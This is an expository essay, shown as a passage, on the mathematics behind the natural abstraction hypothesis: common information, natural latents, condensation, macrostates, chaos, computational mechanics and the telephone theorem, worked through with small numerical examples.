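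The measures also move in opposite directions as the number of parts grows. Suppose three people talk in pairs, and each pair learns one fair bit that the third person doesn't. Any two people then share one bit by either measure. All three share nothing in Gács and Körner's sense, since no bit is known to everyone, but a variable that explains all the dependence among them has to carry three bits. Karakasis and Saad describe the increase to three bits as counterintuitive, because one expects more things to have less in common.

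### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck. You choose a summary $T$ of $X$, possibly with some randomness, that minimises

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

The first term is the size of the summary $T$, the second is how much information $T$ carries about the target $Y$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. As $\beta$ grows without limit, $T$ approaches a minimal sufficient statistic for $Y$.

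For the toss and the noisy report, the best summary is a constant until $\beta$ reaches about 1.56. Above that, $T$ is a noisy copy of the toss that becomes more accurate as $\beta$ rises. A later, deterministic version replaces $I(X;T)$ with the entropy $H(T)$, which also penalizes randomness in the summary. The best summary is then either a constant or the toss itself, and it switches from the constant to the toss at $\beta = 1/0.53$, or about 1.88. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner judge this deterministic version quite close in motivation to Wentworth's idea.

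Both versions need a target to predict. In the three-coin example, the best summary of $(A,B)$ is $A$ for predicting $(A,C)$, but $B$ for predicting a fourth variable that copies $B$. The redundant-information claim needs no named target because each part of the system serves as a target for the others.

### What survives resampling

Wentworth's 2022 definition of redundant information, as whatever survives repeated redrawing of the variables, applies this to every part at once. In the three-coin example, redrawing $(A,B)$ given $(A,C)$ recovers $A$ from the other pair but makes $B$ a fresh toss. Redrawing $(A,C)$ next leaves $A$ unchanged and makes $C$ a fresh toss. However long you continue, $A$ keeps its value, but no information about the original $B$ and $C$ remains. With the toss and the noisy report, each redraw copies the other bit with a one-in-ten chance of error, so the information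 about the start fades to nothing, as it does in the chain of friends who pass on a message.

For two variables with finitely many values, the Gács–Körner variable is the information that survives endless resampling of each variable given the other. We can see why by drawing a line between each value of $X$ and each value of $Y$ that can occur with it. Resampling moves along these lines, so it never leaves the connected group of values where it started, but it eventually erases all information about the starting point within that group. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* defines the common part of two variables as the label of this connected group.

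Resampling has the advantage of allowing degrees of redundancy. If the report is wrong once in a million times, $K$ is zero, but 0.99 of the original bit remains after a thousand redraws, and a physicist would treat it as permanent. Redundancy then depends on how slowly resampling destroys the information, and someone has to choose how many redraws to use.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell introduce natural latents with a drawing. Alice covers a sheet with random green and purple lines. She copies only the green lines and sends them to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they meet two conditions:

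- Mediation: given the latent, the observed parts are independent. Once you know the green lines, Alice's picture tells you nothing more about Bob's.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent from any one part. Either picture shows all the green lines.

A gas in equilibrium almost meets both conditions. Any sizeable part of it gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of well-separated parts are nearly independent given the temperature.

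Mediation is the constraint Wyner used, and redundancy is the one Gács and Körner used. The central theorem is that a variable that mediates between the parts determines every variable that is redundant across them. Let $\Lambda$ be the mediator, and let $R$ be a variable that can be calculated from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Given any value of $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent, so the $R$ calculated from $X_1$ is independent of the $R$ calculated from $X_2$. But the two are always equal, so $R$ is independent of itself, which is possible only if it is constant. $R$ therefore has a single value for each value of $\Lambda$.

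A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, from July 2024, describes a die's bias as the largest piece of information that you can calculate separately from each of two batches of rolls, which is close to the Gács–Körner definition.

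From here it takes only a few steps to show when an exact natural latent exists for two variables. If $W$ is any variable that you can calculate from both $X$ and $Y$, the chain rule gives

$$I(X;Y) = H(W) + I(X;Y|W)$$

Suppose $W$ is a natural latent. The last term is zero by mediation, so $H(W) = I(X;Y)$. Since $K$ is at least $H(W)$ and at most $I(X;Y)$, it equals both. Conversely, suppose $K = I(X;Y)$, and let $W$ be the variable that achieves $K$. The last term is again zero, so $W$ mediates and is redundant, which makes it a natural latent. An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if the Gács–Körner common information equals the mutual information, and in that case Wyner's common information equals both.

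Karakasis and Saad give nearly this argument for when one variable can meet both Gács and Körner's constraint and Wyner's. They also report that Wyner's 1975 paper credits M. Kaplan with an equivalent result, that the measures are equal exactly when you can split each of $X$ and $Y$ into a common part and a private part, with the private parts independent given the common one. Alice and Bob's pair of drawings is an example. Neither Karakasis and Saad's discussion of this case nor Wentworth and Lorell's paper connects common information with natural latents, but the natural latent for two variables and no error is the same mathematical object, which had been in print for almost fifty years.

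### A guarantee of translation

Wentworth and Lorell used this object in a way that Wyner had not considered. In their September 2025 paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observed variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each uses their own latent variable to explain the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is a natural latent.

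If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, which is a mediator, determines it. For the other direction, $X_1$ is itself a mediator, because once $X_1$ is known, it gives no further information about $X_2$, and so is $X_2$, by symmetry. Bob could use either as his latent, so Alice's guarantee holds only if her latent is a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem guarantees translation in only one direction. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks, and they can translate both ways only if his is natural too. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the translation is easy to compute, so it would hold even if one latent were a scrambled version of the other that was impractical to unscramble. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still learn which words refer to which latents.

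The theorem also holds approximately. If the parts are within $\epsilon_{med}$ bits of being independent given the mediator, and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediator leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about it. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol initially considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely. She tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

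The tosses are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{med}$ is zero. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, and the second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. This is about what you'd expect, because 1,000 tosses estimate the bias to within roughly 0.03, and about 6% of the possible biases lie that close to one half. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the bound is correct but about three times the actual value.

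### Approximate latents and a failed proof

Exact natural latents are as fragile as Gács and Körner's measure, so almost everything interesting depends on approximation. A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post on the mathematics calls probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case. Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (June 2024) reports a related weakness, that mixing a distribution with a very small amount of another can spoil its natural latents.

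The conditions for an approximate natural latent can also be too easy to meet. Harwood notes in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that two trivial latents are always available. A latent that copies $Y$ mediates perfectly and has a redundancy error of $H(Y|X)$. A constant latent is perfectly redundant and has a mediation error of $I(X;Y)$. For the toss and the noisy report, these errors are 0.47 and 0.53 bits, so the copy does slightly better, but the constant would do better if the friend were wrong more than about 11% of the time. When Jeremy Gillen searched numerically for the best deterministic latents in one family of distributions, he found almost exactly these two. An approximate natural latent is therefore meaningful only if its error is small compared with the information that the parts share.

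Wentworth and Lorell had begun with a weaker, "stochastic" form of redundancy. It requires only that once you know one part, the others add no information about the latent. You don't have to be able to calculate the latent from that part, so the latent can contain irrelevant noise. As Karakasis and Saad explain, Tandon, Sankar and Poor had earlier used the same condition in a privacy problem, to ensure that a message sent to everyone reveals nothing to a receiver about other people's data beyond what the receiver's own data reveal.

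Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the theorems about deterministic latents are cleaner. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, so does a deterministic one with at most about nine times the error. They wrote the September paper in deterministic terms because they believed this lost no generality. Gillen and Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof, and the forum version of the September paper now carries a note that the proof had a fatal flaw. The paper's own theorems are unaffected because they assume deterministic redundancy.

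Lorell (2026) proved the implication in *Redux*, published in August. He produced the proof with language models over about a month and checked it in the proof language Lean. It shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a function whose three deterministic errors add up to at most a constant times the three stochastic errors of any latent. The constant was 1,771, which commenters cut to 698 and later to 96. One of them also proved a similar bound for any number of variables, though that bound depends on the number.

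Carol's coin shows why the size of the constant matters. The bias mediates perfectly between her two batches, but a second batch always sharpens her estimate of it by about half a bit, so the stochastic errors add up to about 1 bit. With a constant of 96, the theorem guarantees a function with errors of at most about 96 bits, which is useless because the batches share only 3.9 bits and a latent that never varies already achieves an error of 3.9. With a constant of 2, the limit would be about 2 bits, which improves on that trivial latent. Lorell's numerical tests suggested that the true constant is about 1.84, and a commenter later raised the minimum to 1.948.

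A stronger version of the theorem is false. In a comment on the same post, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 described a latent that shows the toss $X$ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. If it shows the toss one time in a hundred and the report is wrong one time in ten, its redundancy error is 0.0047 bits. The only functions that mediate at least as well have a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much, and this ratio grows without limit as the probability of showing the toss falls. The theorem still holds because it adds the errors together, which allows a function to do slightly worse on mediation.

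### The choice of parts

All these definitions start from a list of parts, and their results can depend heavily on that list. In Chan, Lang and Jenner's example, two particles are always on the same side of some point. Suppose that their positions are independent once you know the side, and that the two sides are mirror images. The side is then an exact natural latent over the two positions. But if you describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, the side is no longer a natural latent, because the distance carries no information about it. For the normal variables in the table, two positions with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9 share 1.2 bits, while their midpoint and their difference share none.

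Wentworth replied that physics favours parts that are local in space. The 2025 paper turns this into an explicit premise that the agents can agree on some way to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. They need to agree on only one division and nothing else. This is a weak assumption for two agents who can read the same pair of instruments. The objection remains, however, because the theorem doesn't determine which division a mind will choose, and different divisions can produce different natural latents.

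A related problem is that some information is not carried by any part alone. A single atom gives almost no hint of whether it belongs to a dog, so "dog" is not redundant across atoms. The extreme case is the exclusive-or, in which a third bit records whether two fair coin flips differ. Any two of the three bits are independent of each other, but together they determine the third.

Partial information decomposition is an attempt to measure such cases. It divides what two variables reveal about a target into redundant information that both contain, unique information that only one contains, and synergistic information that appears only when you combine them. Two coins together give one bit about whether they differ, and all of it is synergistic. Researchers listed properties that a measure of redundancy should have, then proved that no measure can have them all, which led to many rival definitions.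 According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth doesn't find this approach useful, because it deals with small systems and he expects redundancy to be well behaved only in large ones.

His definitions give different results for the exclusive-or. Only a constant variable is redundant across the three single bits, so they have no natural latent. But when you resample one bit given the other two, it always returns to its old value, so the 2022 definition counts the entire state, which holds two bits of information, as redundant.

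The usual reply to the worry about atoms is to use larger parts. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 500 rolls give a lot, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends dividing 1,000 rolls into two or three chunks. Redundancy over two or three chunks is enough to show that two agents' latents match. Similarly, a dog's head and its hindquarters are each enough to identify it as a dog. Using larger parts works fairly well for atoms but less well for the exclusive-or, where grouping any two of the three bits into one part makes the remaining bit a natural latent, so each grouping gives a different concept.

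Noise tends to stop information that is spread thinly over many parts from travelling far, as the hypothesis would predict. Suppose a distant observer receives ten bits, each with a one-in-ten chance of error, and combines them to find whether the number of ones is odd or even. The observer gets less than 0.01 bits of information about the true answer. But people build machines that protect such information with error-correcting codes, and an encrypted file can matter a great deal even if every fragment of it looks random.

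### Condensation

In the example of the three people who talk in pairs, each pair has a perfect natural latent, the bit they settled together, but the group has none, because the only variable all three know is a constant. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) addresses this gap by allowing a separate latent for every subset of the observed variables. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) compares the theory's goals and methods to Wentworth's.

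The theory scores a set of latents by how little information you have to retrieve to get what you need. *Condensation and Relevance* compares assigning latents to variables with making a library's card catalogue, which tells you which books to fetch for a given purpose. For any group of observed variables, you add up the information in all the latents that contribute to at least one of them, counting for each latent only what the broader latents above it don't contain. The total is always at least the group's entropy, and a condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every group.

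In the conversation example, each pair can have its own one-bit latent. Describing one person then takes two latents and two bits, and describing any two people, or all three, takes three bits. Each total equals the entropy, so the condensation is perfect. If a single latent holds all three bits, describing one person takes three bits instead of two.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, apply the scores to 36 points on a plane that form four clusters arranged in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the whole set but very badly on a late point taken alone, because recovering that point requires all the points before it. A model with one latent for each cluster's centre, one for each group's centre and one for the clusters' common shape does much better. Its scores are not perfect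 because there are too few points to determine the centres exactly.

In a perfect condensation, you can work out each latent from any single variable to which it contributes, which is the redundancy condition applied to each subset. Eisenstat proved that if two agents have perfect condensations of the same variables, then each subset's latent, taken together with the latents of all larger subsets containing it, is equivalent in the two models. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case, and that any natural latent gives a condensation with at most twice the error. Conversely, a condensation gives every subset a weak natural latent, which you can recover from all but one of the variables. The three bits of conversation are an example, since any two people together know all three.

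Condensation still needs a list of observed variables, and it doesn't help with the exclusive-or. Since any two of those bits are independent, no latent can contribute usefully to more than one of them. So describing all three takes three bits, even though their joint entropy is two.

Its guarantees are also harder to apply to things with structure at many scales. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, gives the example of a tree in a picture. To recover the tree's rough shape from a sample of points, you may need some points from a particular branch, but then the branch's latent is no longer clearly separate from the tree's. The survey suggests that the right result in such cases may be weaker than a one-to-one match. In a random walk, for instance, two agents can divide the path at different moments and record the position at each division. Their latents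 won't match one to one, but a few of one agent's latents will nearly determine each of the other's.

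## Macrostates: why a few large-scale quantities suffice in physics

Natural latents and condensation describe what a good summary would look like, but don't explain why a physical system should have one. Statistical mechanics does explain this for gases and many other systems, although physicists disagree about which explanation is right. A microstate is a complete specification of every particle. A macrostate is a class of microstates with the same values of a few large-scale quantities, such as energy and volume. The air in a sealed jar passes through a vast number of microstates every second but stays in the same macrostate, which alone is enough to predict the force on the lid.

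### Maximum entropy

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, Jaynes (1957) treated discarding detail as a problem of inference. If you know only a few averages for a system, many probability distributions over its microstates will fit them. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something you don't know.

In the standard case, you know the average energy $\bar E$ of a system whose state $i$ has energy $E_i$. You want the probabilities $p_i$ that maximise $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ while satisfying $\sum_i p_i = 1$ and $\sum_i p_i E_i = \bar E$. The usual method is to subtract each constraint from $H$ with an unknown weight, $\lambda$ or $\beta$, and set the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero:

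$$-\ln p_i - 1 - \lambda - \beta E_i = 0$$

Solving for $p_i$ gives the Boltzmann distribution,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta E_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{-\beta E_i}$$

where $Z$ has absorbed $\lambda$, and the known average energy determines $\beta$. This is the distribution that Mandelbrot derived from sufficiency, written for individual states, and $\beta$ is again $1/kT$.

Suppose a molecule can have 0, 1 or 2 units of energy, and the average is half a unit. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 fit that average and have an entropy of 1 bit. Probabilities of 3/4, 0 and 1/4 also fit, with an entropy of 0.81 bits. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average is 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, with an entropy of 1.30 bits. In this distribution, each extra unit of energy multiplies the probability by 0.434.

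Jaynes argued that this justifies the rules of statistical mechanics without any physical argument or experiment, and that even if the predictions were wrong, they would be the best available given what the physicist knew. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) uses the same rule to define a good abstraction. You keep a few summary numbers, fill in everything else with the maximum-entropy distribution, and measure how much the resulting answers to a set of questions differ from the true ones. Millidge calls this difference leakiness. If the molecule's true probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, average energy has zero leakiness for questions about average energy, but 0.30 bits for the question of which level the molecule occupies.

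The rule works with any averages. It treats the average energy no differently from the average of some scrambled function of the molecules' positions, so it doesn't explain why physicists need so few quantities or why they need these particular ones.

### What repeatable experiments show

In *Macroscopic Prediction* (1985), Jaynes argued that if an experiment gives the same large-scale result every time, any microscopic detail that differed between runs must be irrelevant to that result. Experimenters are very unlikely to reproduce details they don't control, so most of those details must be irrelevant. For example, two laboratories that hold the ends of identical copper bars at the same temperatures will measure the same flow of heat, even though the atoms in the two bars move differently. According to *An Undergraduate Reading Of*, a forum guide to the paper, Jaynes's own examples include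 heat conduction, smooth viscous flow, shock waves and lasers.

The argument is simple and persuasive, but "very unlikely" allows exceptions. People who light candles don't control gravity, yet gravity reliably makes candle flames teardrop-shaped on Earth, while flames in orbit are nearly round. The argument also assumes that a result repeats, so it can't be used to predict which results will. In 2021, a reader asked Wentworth whether his project amounted to replacing Jaynes's small and large scales with near and far, and he said yes.

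Other physicists object to treating macrostates as facts about an observer's knowledge. Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, complained that on this view an ice cube melts because somebody has become sufficiently ignorant of it. Shalizi (2004), in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, proved that if entropy is the observer's uncertainty, it should tend to fall, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of a closed system never falls. The laws of classical mechanics are reversible, so carrying a probability distribution forward in time leaves its entropy unchanged, and each new measurement then reduces the observer's uncertainty on average.

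Jaynes had obtained the right direction by maximising entropy again after each step, using only the latest measurement. Shalizi replied that rational inference should not discard earlier data. He preferred to define entropy by the volume of microstates compatible with the current macrostate. He also considered the defence that old measurements soon become nearly useless in practice, but pointed out that this would depend on how the particles move, which Jaynes had hoped to avoid discussing.

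### Chaos and conserved quantities

The particles do move in a way that makes old measurements useless, which Wentworth explains with frictionless billiard balls. A player shoots the first ball along a row in which the gaps are twice as wide as a ball, but gets the angle wrong by a tiny amount $\Delta\theta$. After crossing a gap of width $g$, the ball has drifted sideways by $g\,\Delta\theta$, so it hits the second ball off-centre. The second ball moves off along the line between their centres, which the drift has tilted by $g\,\Delta\theta/D$, where $D$ is a ball's diameter. With $g/D = 2$, each collision doubles the error, and wider gaps make it grow faster.

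An error of a thousandth of a degree therefore grows to about one degree after ten collisions, and after about fifteen the ball misses its neighbour. Aiming a million times more accurately would add only about twenty collisions before the miss.

The motion is deterministic and reversible, so no information about the system can disappear. Predictions still fail because each doubling makes one more binary digit of the starting angle matter, and the player knows only the first few. What the player knew at the start is still true, but it now describes how the large-scale positions are related to tiny, unmeasured digits. This doesn't help predict the positions, just as knowing that two hidden coins match doesn't help in guessing either one.

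Energy is different because elastic collisions conserve it. If you know the total energy to within 1% at the start, you still know it to within 1% a million collisions later. The number of balls and the size of the table don't change either. Momentum isn't conserved, because the balls exchange it with the cushions. In the long run, the best forecast is the most uncertain one consistent with the conserved quantities. This gives a physical reason, which Jaynes's rule lacked, to fix the average energy and not something else. The argument assumes that the motion scrambles everything that isn't conserved. Mathematicians can prove this for some idealised systems, but physicists mostly take it for granted for real ones.

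*Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator*, a later forum post, argues that a few unknown inputs normally make a function's output unpredictable, and that conserved quantities are the exception. One example is a function of a million binary inputs whose binary output is set by a separate coin toss for each combination of inputs. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs has $2^{50}$ possible cases left, and almost exactly half of them give a 1, so that person has less than $10^{-15}$ bits of information about the output. Majority vote is a rare exception, because if the inputs are random, the same 999,950 of them settle the majority about 96% of the time. The post leaves open how to find the insensitive functions of a realistic system.

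Chaos can't account for every human concept. One of Wentworth's readers imagined a document about an ancient event that left no other surviving evidence. Whether the document is accurate may make no predictable difference to the future, yet people understand the question. Wentworth agreed that physical chaos doesn't yield all human abstractions, but maintained that the broader idea of relevance far away does.

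### Fast and slow variables

Few useful quantities are strictly conserved. The temperature of a living room drifts over an evening, but slowly enough to be worth knowing. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied such systems, which they called nearly decomposable. The variables fall into groups, with strong influences inside each group and weak ones between groups. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each group.

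*Complex systems* (2011) quotes the two propositions that Herbert Simon drew from this. You can study one part over short periods as if the rest weren't there, but over long periods the rest affects it, though only through totals or averages. Simon's example, according to Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, was an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. Heat evens out quickly within a room and leaks slowly between rooms, so after a while one temperature per room is enough.

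A small Markov chain shows the effect in numbers. A fly lives in two rooms, each with two corners. Every minute it has a 1% chance of moving to the other room, where it lands in either corner with equal probability. If it stays, it switches corners with probability 30%. To see how fast each fact goes stale, compare the chance that it still holds with the chance that it doesn't. For the room, the difference after one minute is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. For the corner it is $0.99 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.396$, because a fly that changes rooms lands at random. Each further minute multiplies the difference by the same factor again. If all four positions are equally likely at the start, the fly's earlier room or corner gives this many bits about its later one:

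| Minutes elapsed | Room | Corner (left or right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.000000006 |
| 100 | 0.013 | less than $10^{-80}$ |

After ten minutes, only the room is worth remembering. The difference between rooms and corners comes entirely from the rates of movement, so nobody had to decide in advance that rooms matter more.

In this example the room is a perfect summary for predicting later rooms, because the fly is equally likely to leave from either corner. Usually such a summary is only approximate. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how the accuracy of Ando and Simon's approximation depends on the strongest coupling between groups and on the properties of the groups themselves. With this result, we can calculate how good a macrostate is for a finite system over a finite time.

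### States that predict their own future

Suppose the door is now next to the left-hand corner of each room. Each minute, a fly in that corner has a 2% chance of going through to the left-hand corner of the other room, while a fly in the right-hand corner can't leave. An observer who sees only which room the fly is in can now predict its movements better by remembering when it arrived. A fly that has just come in is beside the door, so its chance of leaving in the next minute is 2%. If it stays, the chance falls to 1.4% in the following minute, then to 1.2%, and soon settles at about 1%.

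Computational mechanics, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young began developing in 1989, is a general method for deciding how much of the past to remember. It puts two histories in the same group if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

$$P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}) = P(\text{future} \mid \text{past}')$$

Each group is a causal state. For the observer of the fly, a causal state is the current room and the number of minutes since the last crossing, although the exact number hardly matters after the first few minutes. Causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future, so no coarser grouping predicts as well.

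Shalizi and Moore used causal states to say when a macrostate is a good one. If the current values of the measured quantities predict their own future as well as the entire record of measurements would, they already define good macrostates. Pressure, volume and temperature do this for an ideal gas near equilibrium. If the record improves the prediction, the current measurements leave out something relevant. For example, an iron magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields previously applied to it. A physicist can account for this by either keeping track of those fields or measuring the iron's present magnetisation.

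Measurements can also include information that doesn't help predict later measurements. If you measured the pressure and energy of a litre of gas only once a year, each year's values would be useless for predicting the next year's, so you might as well drop them. Shalizi and Moore showed that once an observer chooses what to measure, the physics determines a unique coarsest set of states that predicts those measurements optimally.

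Shalizi and Moore also calculated how much of a macrostate's information helps predict its future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the fluctuating energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9, or 87%, help predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the microstate takes $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits, and only half of them help predict the microstate even a nanosecond later. Shalizi and Moore call a coarse description emergent if a larger share of its information is predictive than in the detailed description beneath it.

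Causal states resemble natural latents but are guaranteed to satisfy only one of the two conditions. Conditioning on them makes the past and future independent, so they mediate between the two. You can work them out from the past, but often not from the future, so they needn't be redundant. Someone who watched only the fly's later movements couldn't tell exactly how long it had been in the room.

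A deeper difference concerns universality. Shalizi and Moore concluded that "Nature has no preferred questions" and that observers who begin with different measurements will generally end with different macrostates. They listed some puzzles this leaves unsolved, including why a few quantities such as temperature are useful for almost everything, even in systems made of completely different materials. They had no answer and knew of nobody who did. The natural abstraction hypothesis is partly an attempt to answer this question. In 2021, a reader commenting on Wentworth's post about his project recommended Crutchfield's work and Shalizi's thesis to him.

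### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's attempt relies on distance instead of a choice of measurements. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) includes the example of an astronomer who treats other stars as points when calculating the sun's path. The calculation depends on each star's total mass and centre of mass, but hardly at all on how matter is arranged inside it. Similarly, the pull of two equal stars a distance $a$ apart, measured at a distance $d$ from their midpoint along the line through both, exceeds that of a single star of the same total mass at the midpoint by a fraction of about $3a^2/4d^2$. The difference is 0.75% at ten times their separation and less than one part in a million at a thousand times. In principle it never reaches zero, but far enough away even slight noise will hide it.

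The telephone theorem of 2021 is Wentworth's general version of this, and he named it after the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. He surrounds part of the world with a series of nested layers. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. For a hot toaster, the layers could be successive shells of air. If $M_0$ is the state of the toaster and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ are the layers, they form a Markov chain:

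$$M_0 \to M_1 \to M_2 \to \cdots$$

The theorem is that, in the limit of many layers, information about $M_0$ is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that quantities with the same value in one layer as in the next carry all the conserved information.

The proof begins with the data-processing inequality, by which information about $M_0$ can't increase along the chain. The chain rule gives the exact loss at each step:

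$$I(M_0;M_n) - I(M_0;M_{n+1}) = I(M_0;M_n \mid M_{n+1})$$

If $M_1$ holds a finite amount of information about $M_0$, the losses can't total more than that amount, so they must shrink towards zero.

Suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then $M_n$ adds nothing about $M_0$ once you know $M_{n+1}$. Because the chain is Markov, $M_{n+1}$ also adds nothing once you know $M_n$. The two layers must therefore lead to the same conclusions about $M_0$, whatever values they take together:

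$$P(M_0 \mid M_n) = P(M_0 \mid M_{n+1})$$

Let $f_n(M_n)$ be the whole distribution on the left. The equation then becomes $f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1})$, so this quantity does not change from one layer to the next. It also contains all the information $M_n$ has about $M_0$, because a posterior distribution is always a sufficient statistic.

In most real cases the loss approaches zero without reaching it, and a reader pointed out that Wentworth's written proof didn't cover this case. When $M_0$ has finitely many values, a standard theorem of Paul Lévy's covers it, because the theorem implies that the successive distributions $P(M_0 \mid M_n)$ converge with probability one.

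Information can survive even if no individual part of a layer conserves it. Wentworth's example is a piece of string that someone copies by cutting two new pieces to the same length, each with an independent random error of standard deviation $\sigma$, before throwing the original away. Each copy is then copied twice in the same way, and so on. The error in any one string keeps growing. But layer $n$ has $2^n$ strings, and the error in their average has variance

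$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right)$$

which never exceeds $\sigma^2$. The average length hardly changes between late layers, so it still reveals roughly how long the original was. Had each string produced only one copy, the variance would have grown by $\sigma^2$ every time and eventually swamped the message. This is the connection between distance and redundancy, because having many noisy copies protects what one copy would lose.

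Wentworth says the idea came from thinking about chaos. He noticed that only conserved quantities stay predictable in a chaotic system, and tried to extend this to systems with random noise. He then decided that the result applied only to deterministic systems and dropped it for two and a half months. He valued the finished theorem partly because looking for quantities that match in neighbouring layers, though still difficult, is much easier for a computer than averaging over everything between two distant parts.

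### Objections to the telephone theorem

One reader called the mathematics close to a tautology, which is a fair description of the proof. The summary the theorem guarantees is the posterior distribution itself, which is sufficient by definition, and the rest of the proof amounts to the fact that a quantity that can't go below zero can't keep falling forever. Wentworth wanted summaries like temperature, but the theorem doesn't show how to derive anything so convenient from a posterior distribution.

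Another reader noted that information can disappear and come back, as when a listener who missed a remark asks the speaker to repeat it. The theorem still holds in this case, because a Markov blanket has to include the speaker's memory. But the layers in a world with memories and books can therefore be much stranger than shells of air.

The infinite limit is a more serious problem. A gear's speed matters to the machine around it and perhaps across the room, but not in another galaxy, so in the limit it would count as lost under the theorem, along with the velocity of every atom. Similarly, if the fly has even a 1% chance of changing rooms, information about both its room and its corner eventually falls to zero, so the two are equivalent under the theorem. It is more useful to know that information about the room lasts about an hour and information about the corner a few minutes. A reader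 suggested asking how far information travels, in orders of magnitude, instead of whether it travels forever. Ando and Simon's approach gives that kind of answer for systems with clearly separated rates, but the telephone theorem gives no rates.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a similar complaint in 2023. He shared the hope behind natural abstractions and had arrived at it independently, but he found Wentworth's technical ideas about them oversold. He criticized in detail a closely related theorem about the resampling definition. The theorem holds only for infinitely many variables, and Soares constructed an example in which the information in the infinite system differs from the limit of the information in larger and larger finite ones. Soares reported that Wentworth corrected a sign but accepted the point. He then asked what we could learn from the theorem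 about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Physicists also use infinite limits, but they usually know that large finite systems come close to them. Soares thought someone could plausibly repair the theorem and said he would like to see it done.

The theorem also doesn't limit how large the surviving summary is. A gas conserves three numbers, but living things copy billions of letters of DNA with very few errors, and starlight can carry a detailed image for thousands of years. When a reader objected that starlight travels in a single hop, Wentworth answered that it passes through many layers of space and that each one conserves the information almost perfectly. This answer defends the theorem but concedes that a great deal of information can survive. Another reader pointed out that every pixel of a person's vision counts as information from a distance, and that people's models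 of the world are far smaller than that.

Wentworth acknowledged this gap from the start. He wrote that if a system has a mole of variables and its summary needs a mole minus ten million, the summary isn't much help, and that only experiments can show how small real summaries are. He also hoped to find simple conditions that would keep the number of conserved quantities low, so that he could apply his generalised theorem about exponential families.

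In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), Wentworth wrote that the telephone theorem had been his main foundation for about a year and a half, and proposed a better one based on resampling. The information that survives resampling includes the telephone theorem's summaries for every way of dividing the system into layers, so nobody has to choose a particular division. The result still applied only in the limit of very large systems. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents don't need that limit and apply to as few as two variables, with explicit error bounds. They can also describe quantities that change slowly rather than staying constant, since a variable that barely changes between two observations is close to a natural latent if everything else has been scrambled between them.

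## Renormalization: which details survive a change of scale

The telephone theorem doesn't show how far a particular detail travels, but physicists already had a method, renormalization, for calculating something very similar. It means repeatedly coarse-graining a physical model, rescaling it and tracking how its parameters change. Leo Kadanoff supplied the main idea in 1966, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a general theory, the renormalization group, in 1971.

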